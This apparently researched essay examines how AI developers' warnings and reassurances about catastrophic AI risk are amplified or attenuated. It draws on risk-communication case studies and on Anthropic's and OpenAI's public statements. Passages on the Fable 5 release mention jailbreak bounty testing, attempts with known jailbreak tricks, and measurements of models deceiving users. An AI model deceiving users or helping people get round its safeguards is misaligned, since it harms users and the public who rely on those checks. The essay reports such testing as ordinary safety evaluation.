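# How AI developers' warnings and reassurances shape public perception of AI risk

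## How societies amplify or play down a risk

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tell the public that advanced AI could one day cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction, but also that the models they now sell are safe to use. How people react depends partly on what these messages say, and also on who passes them on, what gets left out along the way and what listeners already believed. Researchers have studied such processes for decades, mostly for nuclear power, chemicals and waste, and the best-known attempt to combine their findings is the social amplification of risk framework. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause uproar, while those they rate as serious attract little notice.

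Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths counts the same as one certain death. Most people see a difference between the two, because they also weigh whether they chose the exposure, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar the hazard is and how bad it could get. Kasperson and colleagues also considered how concern and response change as information about a hazard passes through people and institutions. They call a rise amplification and a fall attenuation.

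### From an event to its ripples

Any event that reveals a hazard, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of polluted soil, can start the process. The event produces signals, or pieces of information about the hazard. People pick up a few first-hand and get the rest through stations, the framework's word for any person or body that receives, alters and passes on information about a risk. The 1988 list of stations includes the scientists who assess a risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, and circles of friends and colleagues, and every listener also acts as a station.

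A station filters incoming information and interprets what remains, usually with mental shortcuts. It then attaches values to the information, checks its interpretation against what its peers think, and decides whether to tolerate the risk or act against it. Kasperson and colleagues use a factory chimney to illustrate the layers of a message. The message may contain the fact that the chimney emits a certain amount of a pollutant each day, the inference that the emission threatens health, and the judgement that it exceeds the permitted level. It may also contain symbols, such as the phrase "big business". The researchers suspected that stations change a message most by adding or removing symbols.

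They named four features of information that drive amplification:

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage pulls attention towards one hazard and away from others, whether or not the coverage is accurate, and it brings old accidents back to mind.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and official spokespeople lose credibility.
- **Drama.** After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, headlines announcing thousands of dead made the event easier to remember and nuclear power easier to imagine as a catastrophe.
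- **Symbolism.** Nuclear energy calls up mushroom clouds, and solar power calls up warmth.

These were hypotheses, and they drew surprisingly little scrutiny. Kasperson, who led the original paper, restated the framework with Webler and colleagues in *The social amplification of risk framework* (2022). They acknowledge that nobody had examined the four features in depth until a study of offshore wind projects in the same journal issue.

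In the second stage, people and institutions respond to the information. Their response depends heavily on the event's signal value, which is how much future danger people infer from it, apart from the harm it did. A train crash that kills many people may disturb society rather little, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm if people take it to mean that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. Politics and stigma also affect the response. Parties and campaigns take up risks as causes, and stigma leads people to avoid a place or product.

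Ripple effects are the consequences beyond the first harm, such as lost trust, market losses or new laws, and they often reach bystanders. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, rival French producers celebrated until worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. Ripple effects can also spread from one technology to another. Kasperson and colleagues describe in their 2022 article a set of British workshops on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The refrain there was "But they told us it was safe," because an earlier dispute over fracking for gas had led participants to distrust assurances of safety.

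### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control-room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not realise that coolant was escaping and cut back the emergency water. Part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the roughly 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem above background, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. Investigators could tie no physical illness to the radiation released. The commission's own performance was at issue in the accident, but studies from Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh reached the same conclusion.

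*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, opened in more than six hundred American cinemas twelve days before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so news of the accident reached a public that had just been shown a fictional one. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) follows, almost hour by hour, how people and organisations relayed information about the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored the history but, by Walker's account, did not control it. On Saturday 31 March, a vice president of the utility that ran the plant suggested to reporters that the crisis was over. About an hour later, Harold Denton, the commission's senior official at the site, told them it would not be over until the reactor reached cold shutdown.

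The worst panic came that evening, over a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor vessel. The experts the commission consulted thought the bubble might become flammable in two or three days on the most pessimistic assumptions, and that an explosion would take longer. The commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said in public only that an explosion was a concern and that his staff were working on it. An Associated Press reporter then wrote a story that included both caveats and an anonymous official's estimate that the bubble could reach a "critical point" within two days. At 8:23 p.m. the AP sent an advisory containing little more than the story's opening sentence. A second bulletin added the two-day figure. By the time the full story followed at 9:02, radio stations had broadcast the advisory and television channels had run it across the bottom of the screen. About 42,000 people left home that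 evening and the next day.

This is a clear example of filtering, because the alarming sentence spread faster than its qualifications. Symbolism probably helped it spread. In a Harris poll that April, 66% of respondents thought a failed nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", up from 39% four years before, although a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. Walker thinks the confusion with hydrogen bombs added a good deal to the fear, but concedes that nobody can measure how much.

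The Senate held a hearing within a week of the accident, and on 6 May at least 65,000 people attended an anti-nuclear rally in Washington. According to the NRC, the lasting changes include new operator training, better instruments and at least two resident inspectors for every plant. Kasperson and colleagues note that the response may also have added to the physical hazard, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

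Public opinion shifted less after the accident than is usually claimed. A New York Times–CBS poll just afterward found that 46% supported building more nuclear plants, down from 69%, but the earlier figure dates from July 1977, so other events may have contributed to the drop. Harris found a smaller drop, from 57% in October 1978 to 52%. In a Gallup survey, 65% opposed closing the existing plants.

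Reassurance also worked better than the framework would suggest. The framework paper expresses doubt that calming claims can offset frightening ones, and cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Yet by Walker's account, Denton's press conference at 11 p.m. that Saturday did much to end the panic. Denton spoke openly about what he did not know, and he turned out to be right about the bubble. One local resident contrasted this "ordinary guy" with the know-it-alls at the utility.

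### Radon in the home

Radon is a radioactive gas with no colour, taste or smell that seeps from the ground into buildings. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World* (Vázquez-Herrero, García-Orosa and López-García, 2025) attributes between 3% and 14% of lung cancers to radon, depending on the country and the method of calculation. It is the leading cause of lung cancer among people who do not smoke, and it does far more harm to health than the release at Three Mile Island did.

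Radon, though, has no equivalent of a stuck valve or a siren to start the process, and householders learn of it only by measuring. The stations therefore have little to pass on. In Vázquez-Herrero and colleagues' 2023 survey of 1,985 adults in Spain, 31% said they had ever received information about radon from the media. The volume of information is low, there is little public dispute, and there is no drama because the cancers look like any other lung cancers. Symbolically, radon counts as "natural", with no company or official to blame. Three quarters of the respondents wrongly believed that they could lower the risk by not living near polluting factories, which looks like an attempt to find someone to blame.

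About 70% of respondents knew that radon causes cancer, but only 46% reported taking any protective measure. The most common was improving the building's ventilation, which people also do for other reasons. Most did not know how to get a radon test. People who had heard about radon in the media tended to know more about it, but protective action was more closely associated with conversation and local sources. A single survey cannot establish whether the information came before the action.

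People can take their neighbours' inaction as a signal about a risk. *Radon Risk and Remediation*, a review of the psychology of the problem, describes a district of Ireland where one house had radon at 245 times the national reference level. Residents there said they would not test because nobody else had. For *Residents' perceptions of radon health risks*, Khan and Chreim (2019) interviewed 35 people in the Canadian capital region, where long winters and building design increase exposure. They also found poor awareness and very little preventive action.

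When a society plays down a risk, the result is mostly inaction. Householders do not test for radon, builders do not seal floors against it, and it continues to cause cancer. In Spain, the pressure for stricter rules came from the EU, whose law obliges governments to inform the public about radon. The EU penalised Spain for delay, but only about a third of the respondents had heard about this.

### What happens to a message passed from person to person

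In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used a version of the children's whispering game to try to isolate what one station does to a message, which case histories cannot do. They ran 15 chains of about ten participants each in Germany. The subject was triclosan, a widely used antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. Participants knew essentially nothing about it. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views, which the researchers had taken from the first page of a Google search. That person then discussed triclosan freely with a second, the second with a third, and so on. The researchers transcribed every conversation, tracked 61 items of information and had two coders mark each sentence from the informed speaker as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan.

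Most of the facts were lost. In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 items. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all of them distorted. Participants also introduced seven new items, two of which lasted to the end. The chains became less alike as they went on. At the first position, an average of 53% of the items in one chain were missing from another, and by the tenth position the average was 87%. One chain ended with a conversation about breastfeeding and another with one about Greenpeace protests.

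Negative sentences disappeared more slowly than positive ones, so the messages became more alarming as they got shorter. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the negative sentences remained at the tenth position in the chain, compared with about 11% of the positive ones. People who ended up more worried tended to drop the reassuring parts, and less worried people tended to do the opposite, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

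Listeners moved part of the way towards what they heard. The researchers summarised this in a rule, with worry on a scale from 0 to 1:

new worry = old worry + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old worry)

Someone whose opinion starts at 0.4, on a scale where higher is more negative, moves to 0.58 after hearing a message whose opinionated sentences are 80% negative. That person then passes on a message shifted towards the new opinion, and the loop repeats. In computer simulations, a balanced message sent into a group of worried people soon became alarming. After 50 transmissions, the message had nearly always become strongly alarming or strongly reassuring, and a balanced message in a balanced group could become either by chance.

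More alarming messages do not necessarily make people more worried. The fitted line sat 0.14 below the rule, so participants whose message matched their earlier worry tended to finish somewhat less worried. A weakness in the study's design probably explains this. Nobody knew of triclosan beforehand, so the "before" question asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally. The chains also cut people off from the original articles, whereas most people who hear about a hazard from a friend can look it up.

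### Objections and replies

One criticism of the framework is that its electronic metaphor treats audiences as passive receivers. Kasperson and colleagues conceded in 1988 that communication is more complicated than the metaphor implies, and they gave audiences an active role by treating each recipient as a station. The triclosan chains support them on this, since participants reworked the message to suit their own opinions. In their 2022 restatement, Kasperson and colleagues note that on social media the same person both receives and broadcasts messages, often with self-promotion in mind, while ranking algorithms determine which posts spread. They question how "social" the amplification still is. They also cite work showing that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another, changes that an average level of public concern can hide.

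A more damaging criticism is that the framework can fit any outcome once the outcome is known. Three Mile Island and radon were both chosen as examples afterwards. If Pennsylvania had stayed calm in 1979, an analyst could have credited Denton and called the episode attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues replied in 2022 that they offer "a conceptual framework and not a theory", which helps researchers sort evidence and form hypotheses and need not predict anything. They also report, without disputing it, that a study of the American opioid crisis found the framework useful for organising the history but not for forecasting or for judging whether the response had been appropriate.

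That is a fair answer, but it means that no number of case studies can confirm the framework as a whole. Researchers can still test its parts. The triclosan experiment tested transmission between individuals. For volume, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* summarises a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh. When media attention to the risks of genetically modified food increased, people saw more risk and less benefit. When coverage subsided, perceived risk fell again, as one would expect if volume matters. But perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year, which the four features do not predict.

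The oldest objection to the framework is that saying society has amplified a risk seems to require a correct level to compare with. Two commentators, Arie Rip and Steve Rayner, raised this in the journal issue that introduced the framework. *It was like the Titanic*, a blog essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research institute, argues that an analyst can count tweets about the Zika virus but cannot say how many would be too many. People can also use the labels politically, calling a risk amplified to tell worried people that they are overreacting, or attenuated to demand action. The essay also accuses the framework of confusing "louder" with "riskier". If a neglected hazard grows more dangerous, then amplification and attenuation both make a risk riskier, and the metaphor no longer works.

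Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote in 1988 that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and suggested that a strong public reaction can correct a technical assessment that left out real harms. But they also warned that attenuation can lead to "underestimation and underresponse", which assumes that a risk has a correct value. Later writers, notably Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett, tried to remove the inconsistency by no longer judging public reactions against expert assessments. They study how each group in a controversy comes to see the others as hysterical or complacent. The 2022 restatement treats this as an answer to Rayner. The approach is consistent, but it gives a researcher no basis for telling the Irish householders who would not test that they underestimated their risk.

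From here on, amplification means only that concern or response rose as information passed through people and institutions, and attenuation means that it fell. Neither word implies that the starting level was right. Judging whether people ought to worry more requires evidence about the hazard itself. Cancer statistics provide that evidence for radon, and they show that most households worry too little about it. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI, so we can't determine from a poll whether a rise in public worry about them is an overreaction or a late correction.

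### When the maker of the hazard is also the messenger

Companies have a small role in the 1988 scheme. They aren't listed as a separate station, and the diagrams mainly show a corporation being harmed by ripple effects, through lost sales and new regulation. AI developers have a larger role because they create the hazard, hold the best evidence about it and are a leading station for news of it. Their staff build the models, run many of the tests, choose which results to publish and explain them to the press.

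Like AI developers, the utility at Three Mile Island owned the hazard and took the readings, but a regulator with engineers on the site could contradict it within about an hour. Radon is a weaker comparison because nobody owns the hazard. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies are more similar to AI developers, but they used what they knew to reassure the public, whereas AI developers both warn and reassure.

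Those who hold the evidence about a risk can filter it before any reporter or campaigner hears of the risk. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had no product to sell, was under pressure over contaminated food and water. It focused its assessment on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air.

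They also observed that listeners do not separate a message from its source, and that people would doubt the impartiality of a press release from the nuclear industry. They presumably had a reassuring press release in mind, and did not discuss a company warning that its own product might be catastrophic.

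## What AI developers have said about danger and safety

Public worry about AI grew without an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the social amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when a significant link between AI and risk entered public awareness, and where it came from. Most of the risk imagery they found concerned existential risk, meaning events that threaten human extinction, and it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They traced it to experts who took public positions on the subject. They call these experts the "real movers" of risk perception up to that time, since no disaster had shaped it.

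The date fits other evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published that December, opens by describing the media as "buzzing" over comments by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and a book on superintelligence by the Oxford professor Nick Bostrom. Musk ran car and rocket companies, Hawking was a physicist and Bostrom is a philosopher, so none of them was warning about an AI model he sold.

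Twitter users are a skewed sample of the public, though, and Neri and Cozman did not trace how the warnings spread from one account to the next, which they acknowledge would take a network analysis. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of the experts' words from the effect of the newspapers that repeated them. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) compared experts with other Twitter users who posted about AI. Both groups' tweets were mostly positive, but the experts' tweets were more negative than the other users'.

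Neri and Cozman mention government policy initiatives and the founding of new companies and institutes among the ripple effects of the warnings. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which dates from 2015, has said the company was founded on a belief in both the benefits of AI and its "serious risks", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders say they started the company in large part to avoid AI's dangers. The early warnings may therefore have helped create the companies that now issue many of the warnings.

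### Four kinds of message

Developers send four kinds of message about danger and safety. A warning describes possible harm. A reassurance is a claim that a product or plan is safe enough. A promise of benefit describes the good the technology will do. A disclosure reports an incident or test result, whether or not it flatters the company. Many documents mix these kinds, and the mixture depends a good deal on the channel and audience.

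Developers often publish warnings as essays, which anyone can read and which the company can word as it likes. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", which argued that AI might soon improve itself with little human input, and that this could increase the risk of humans losing control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the central proposal, that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Although the essay was public, only governments and rival developers could do much about such a proposal.

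Warnings also appear in securities filings, which companies write for investors under legal disclosure rules. In October 2026, a month after a new round of warnings from inside the industry, Anthropic published its S-1, the form a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By Ortutay's count, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

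The number of pages a company spends on risk is weak evidence of how worried it is. Companies must disclose risks to prospective shareholders, and Anthropic's list includes the chance that key staff will leave. Readers also disagree about whether the filing emphasizes the danger or plays it down. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot", because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem. Nolan is comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, seems to be comparing it with what the company has written elsewhere.

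Reassurances tend to concern products already on sale. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, told business customers deciding whether to build on the model that it came "with strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". AWS did not train the model, but it resells access to it and passed on Anthropic's reassurance, which makes AWS a station in the framework's sense.

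Of developers' messages about AI, promises of benefit reach the widest audience because they appear in television commercials. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), by a media scholar who studied more than seventy AI commercials, describes some in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. People who see these commercials but don't read developers' essays or filings will know the industry mainly as a maker of household helpers.

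Developers disclose the results of pre-release tests in model safety reports, usually called system cards, written for researchers, officials and large customers. Anthropic summarises one such result in its release announcement for Fable 5. In an automated assessment, the model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, similar to that of the company's previous model.

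A disclosure can also serve as any of the other three kinds of statement. When a developer reports that its model has found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, a security official may take that as a warning, and a customer may take it as proof that the model is good at programming. Outsiders can sometimes check a disclosure, which distinguishes it from the other kinds. A programmer who maintains the software can confirm that a reported flaw existed, but nobody can confirm a forecast of human extinction this way.

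### The open letter and the extinction statement of 2023

Until 2023, the best-known warnings came mostly from people outside the leading AI companies. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which still came largely from outsiders. Serazio quotes its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The signatories, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

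Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did sign this statement, along with many academics.

The statement described a worse outcome than the letter had, but its signatories asked for much less. The letter's signatories wanted developers to stop a particular activity by a particular date, which would have delayed the leading companies and cost them money. The statement committed nobody to anything, so a developer could sign it and go on to train a larger model. The signatories may have been sincere, but their signatures are little evidence of what they were willing to give up.

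Being a single alarming sentence probably helped the statement spread. People dropped most of the facts from the triclosan messages when retelling them, but this statement had few facts to drop. The signatures also meant that the warning now came from the people building the technology, so from then on journalists could report that these people thought it might kill everyone.

### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

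On 16 May 2023, between the letter and the statement, Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice. Altman told the senators that people were anxious about how AI could change their lives, and added, "We are too" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

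Altman reassured senators about GPT-4 but warned them about later models. He said GPT-4 was more likely to be truthful and to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability (Good Morning America, 2023). He immediately added that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" (CNN, 2023). When senators discussed a national AI regulator, he supported the idea, according to *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

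Altman returned on 8 May 2025, this time to the commerce committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive during President Trump's time in office. He used the term to mean a system that could tackle complex problems at human level in many fields. He expected "super assistants" that year and scientific breakthroughs the next. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, and described a $500 billion investment in it.

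Altman devoted three sentences of the four-page statement to danger. He wrote that the technology would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, that it would "create new risk areas", and that OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, and he believed that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He still described the stakes as high, but he now named a different threat for the country to prevent, which was an authoritarian version of AI prevailing over an American-led one.

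Altman's position on government had also changed. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he and three other executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, and calls this "a notable shift in posture" for some of them. The setting explains part of this change. The Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing is titled *Winning the AI Race* (2025), which encourages talk of competition, and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". Altman was answering a different question, so his different answer does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind.

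Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four executives whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to support the development of AI standards. The executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave each said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Voluntary standards are a much milder measure than the regulator he had supported two years before. The hearing's friendly atmosphere cannot fully explain the change in his position, because the other three executives testified there too.

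### Those who reject the catastrophic claims

Some prominent people in the industry think the warnings are wrong. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous", and he was as blunt in *The Wall Street Journal* the next year. He argued that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and fell short of a house cat in these respects. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and engineers need not build it into machines. He expected people to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving the design as they go.

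LeCun's argument about ability has held up poorly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that one of its models had carried out more than a week of largely autonomous research in genomics, which is hard to do without planning. Greater ability doesn't refute his separate argument about motives. But a machine might do great harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, without any wish to dominate, so he would also need to show that developers can reliably control what their models pursue.

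Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips for training AI, has objected to the warnings and to their effect. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that safe development happens in the open, where others can examine it. Nvidia profits when more companies build AI, which gives Huang a reason to reassure the public.

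A company can reject the idea that AI will cause human extinction and still take other dangers seriously. In April 2026, Anthropic judged a new model too good at hacking to release widely and set up a programme in response, which Nvidia and AWS both joined. The claim that AI will wipe out humanity requires different evidence from the claim that a particular model can break into a particular operating system, and a person can accept either one without the other. Reports that divide the industry into "doomers" and optimists tend to miss this distinction.

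### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic warned about Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose existence had leaked in March. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wrote that the fallout "could be severe".

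Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to a small group. Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners received access for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available, but said it eventually wanted to let users deploy models of the same class safely and at scale. It said it first needed "to make progress" on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model first.

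Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model that it had "made safe for general use". The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as apparent attempts to use the model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier detects one of these, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. On the same day, it offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

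The release came five days after "When AI Builds Itself". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that it also came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, OpenAI and Anthropic both spent the fortnight warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation. Both also released their most powerful models yet, gave away developer tools and filed to go public.

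Alternation is the term for one developer issuing both warnings and reassurances, at different times or to different audiences. It applies whether or not the developer is being honest.

### Contradiction or condition

A developer can alternate between warnings and reassurances without contradicting itself. In April, Anthropic said, roughly, that a model of this class would be dangerous to release without adequate safeguards. When it released one in June, it said, in effect, that adequate safeguards were in place. Both statements can be true. The release would have contradicted the April statement if Anthropic had said that such a model was too dangerous to release under any circumstances.

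However, any company can attach a condition to a warning after the fact. Four questions help to tell whether the condition was doing any work:

1. Did the developer state the condition before it had a product to release under it?
2. Was the condition definite enough that an outsider could have said it was not met?
3. Has anyone outside the company produced evidence that it is now met?
4. Does the developer still hold back whatever fails the condition?

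If the developer stated the condition before offering the reassurance, and the condition has been met, the reassurance follows from the warning. If the developer first states the condition when it offers the reassurance, or tones down the warning while the condition remains unmet, it has changed its message and should explain the change to the public.

Anthropic does well on the first and last questions. It published the condition in April, and in June it restricted the version without cybersecurity safeguards to the approved organisations.

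It does poorly on the second, because almost any work on safeguards would satisfy the condition "to make progress". In June, Anthropic restated the condition more strictly, saying it had hoped to release such models once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". Neither version included a number, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards should withstand. Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for research at the company, told Nolan that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place". That confidence may well have been justified, but outsiders had no agreed threshold to check it against.

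The evidence on the third question is mixed. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bounty programme produced none. One external partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But Anthropic also disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The company said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. "Safe for general use" therefore means something weaker than a customer might suppose. Anthropic itself reported all these results, including the unfavourable one.

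Anthropic's message was conditional, and the company kept to its condition, though it worded the condition loosely and decided for itself when it had met it. It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had fallen short that June. The company wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", and it accepted overly broad blocking to do so. This can be read as caution, since it chose to block too much, or as haste, since it did not wait for better filters.

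Anthropic suspended both models in June because of an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's notice that the department had lifted the controls. The episode shows that a government can restrict access to a model despite its developer's reassurances. It doesn't settle whether the safeguards worked, because export controls govern who may obtain a technology.

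Altman fares worse on the same questions. In 2023 he called government intervention critical as models became more powerful. By May 2025 models had become more powerful and Congress had created no AI regulator, yet he was asking for a light touch. Two years of experience with widely used models might have given him good reasons to change his mind. But in his written statement to the senators, he did not explain what had made intervention less necessary, beyond OpenAI's own testing and transparency. That looks much more like a changed message than the release of Fable 5 does.

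"When AI Builds Itself" shows a weakness in the test. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not promise to slow down itself. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, it would do so only along with the rest of the industry. Releasing a stronger model five days after the essay was therefore consistent with it, and further releases would have been too, as long as rivals had not agreed to stop. A developer whose promise depends on what others do can be consistent without ever having to act on its warning. There may be sound reasons for such a condition, because a company that stops alone might hand the lead to a less careful one. But since the developer may never have to keep the promise, listeners can learn little from it about how seriously the developer takes the danger.

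Conditions also get lost as news outlets repeat a developer's message. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, then explained the company's longer-term aim. In June, the magazine wrote that the company had "initially deemed Mythos-class models too dangerous to release", although the same article later described the new safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) kept the condition by including the blocked abilities in the headline. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware dropped it. The site wrote that the company had called its model too powerful to release "just a few weeks ago" and was now talking about a pause while teaching its AI to build itself, and asked below the headline whether this was "more marketing hype". A reader who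 saw only that article would see a company contradicting itself and would have some reason to doubt its next warning.

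## When people believe a company that warns about its own product

People who doubt a company's warning will probably ask what the company gains from giving it, as they do with most speakers. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but over time they tended to stop connecting the content with its source and their scepticism faded. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of similar experiments, concluded that credible sources usually persuade more, though not under all conditions.

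People have an obvious reason to distrust a speaker whose message serves the speaker's own interests, such as a company that says its product is safe. An AI developer that warns about AI seems to be speaking against its own interests, and psychologists have also studied how people respond to messages of that kind.

### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with a convicted criminal, who argued for giving courts and prosecutors either more power or less. Other students read the same arguments from a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook *Being Human* cites the study to show that people tend to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

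Psychologists explain the result with two principles from Harold Kelley's work. Discounting happens when a listener can see an ordinary motive for a statement, such as money, and so thinks it less likely that the facts prompted it. Augmentation happens when the speaker had a motive to say the opposite, so the listener assumes the facts were strong enough to overcome that motive.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken used these principles in 1978 to separate two kinds of suspicion. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk permanently ruining the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers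 told some participants that he had worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmental ones. They also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

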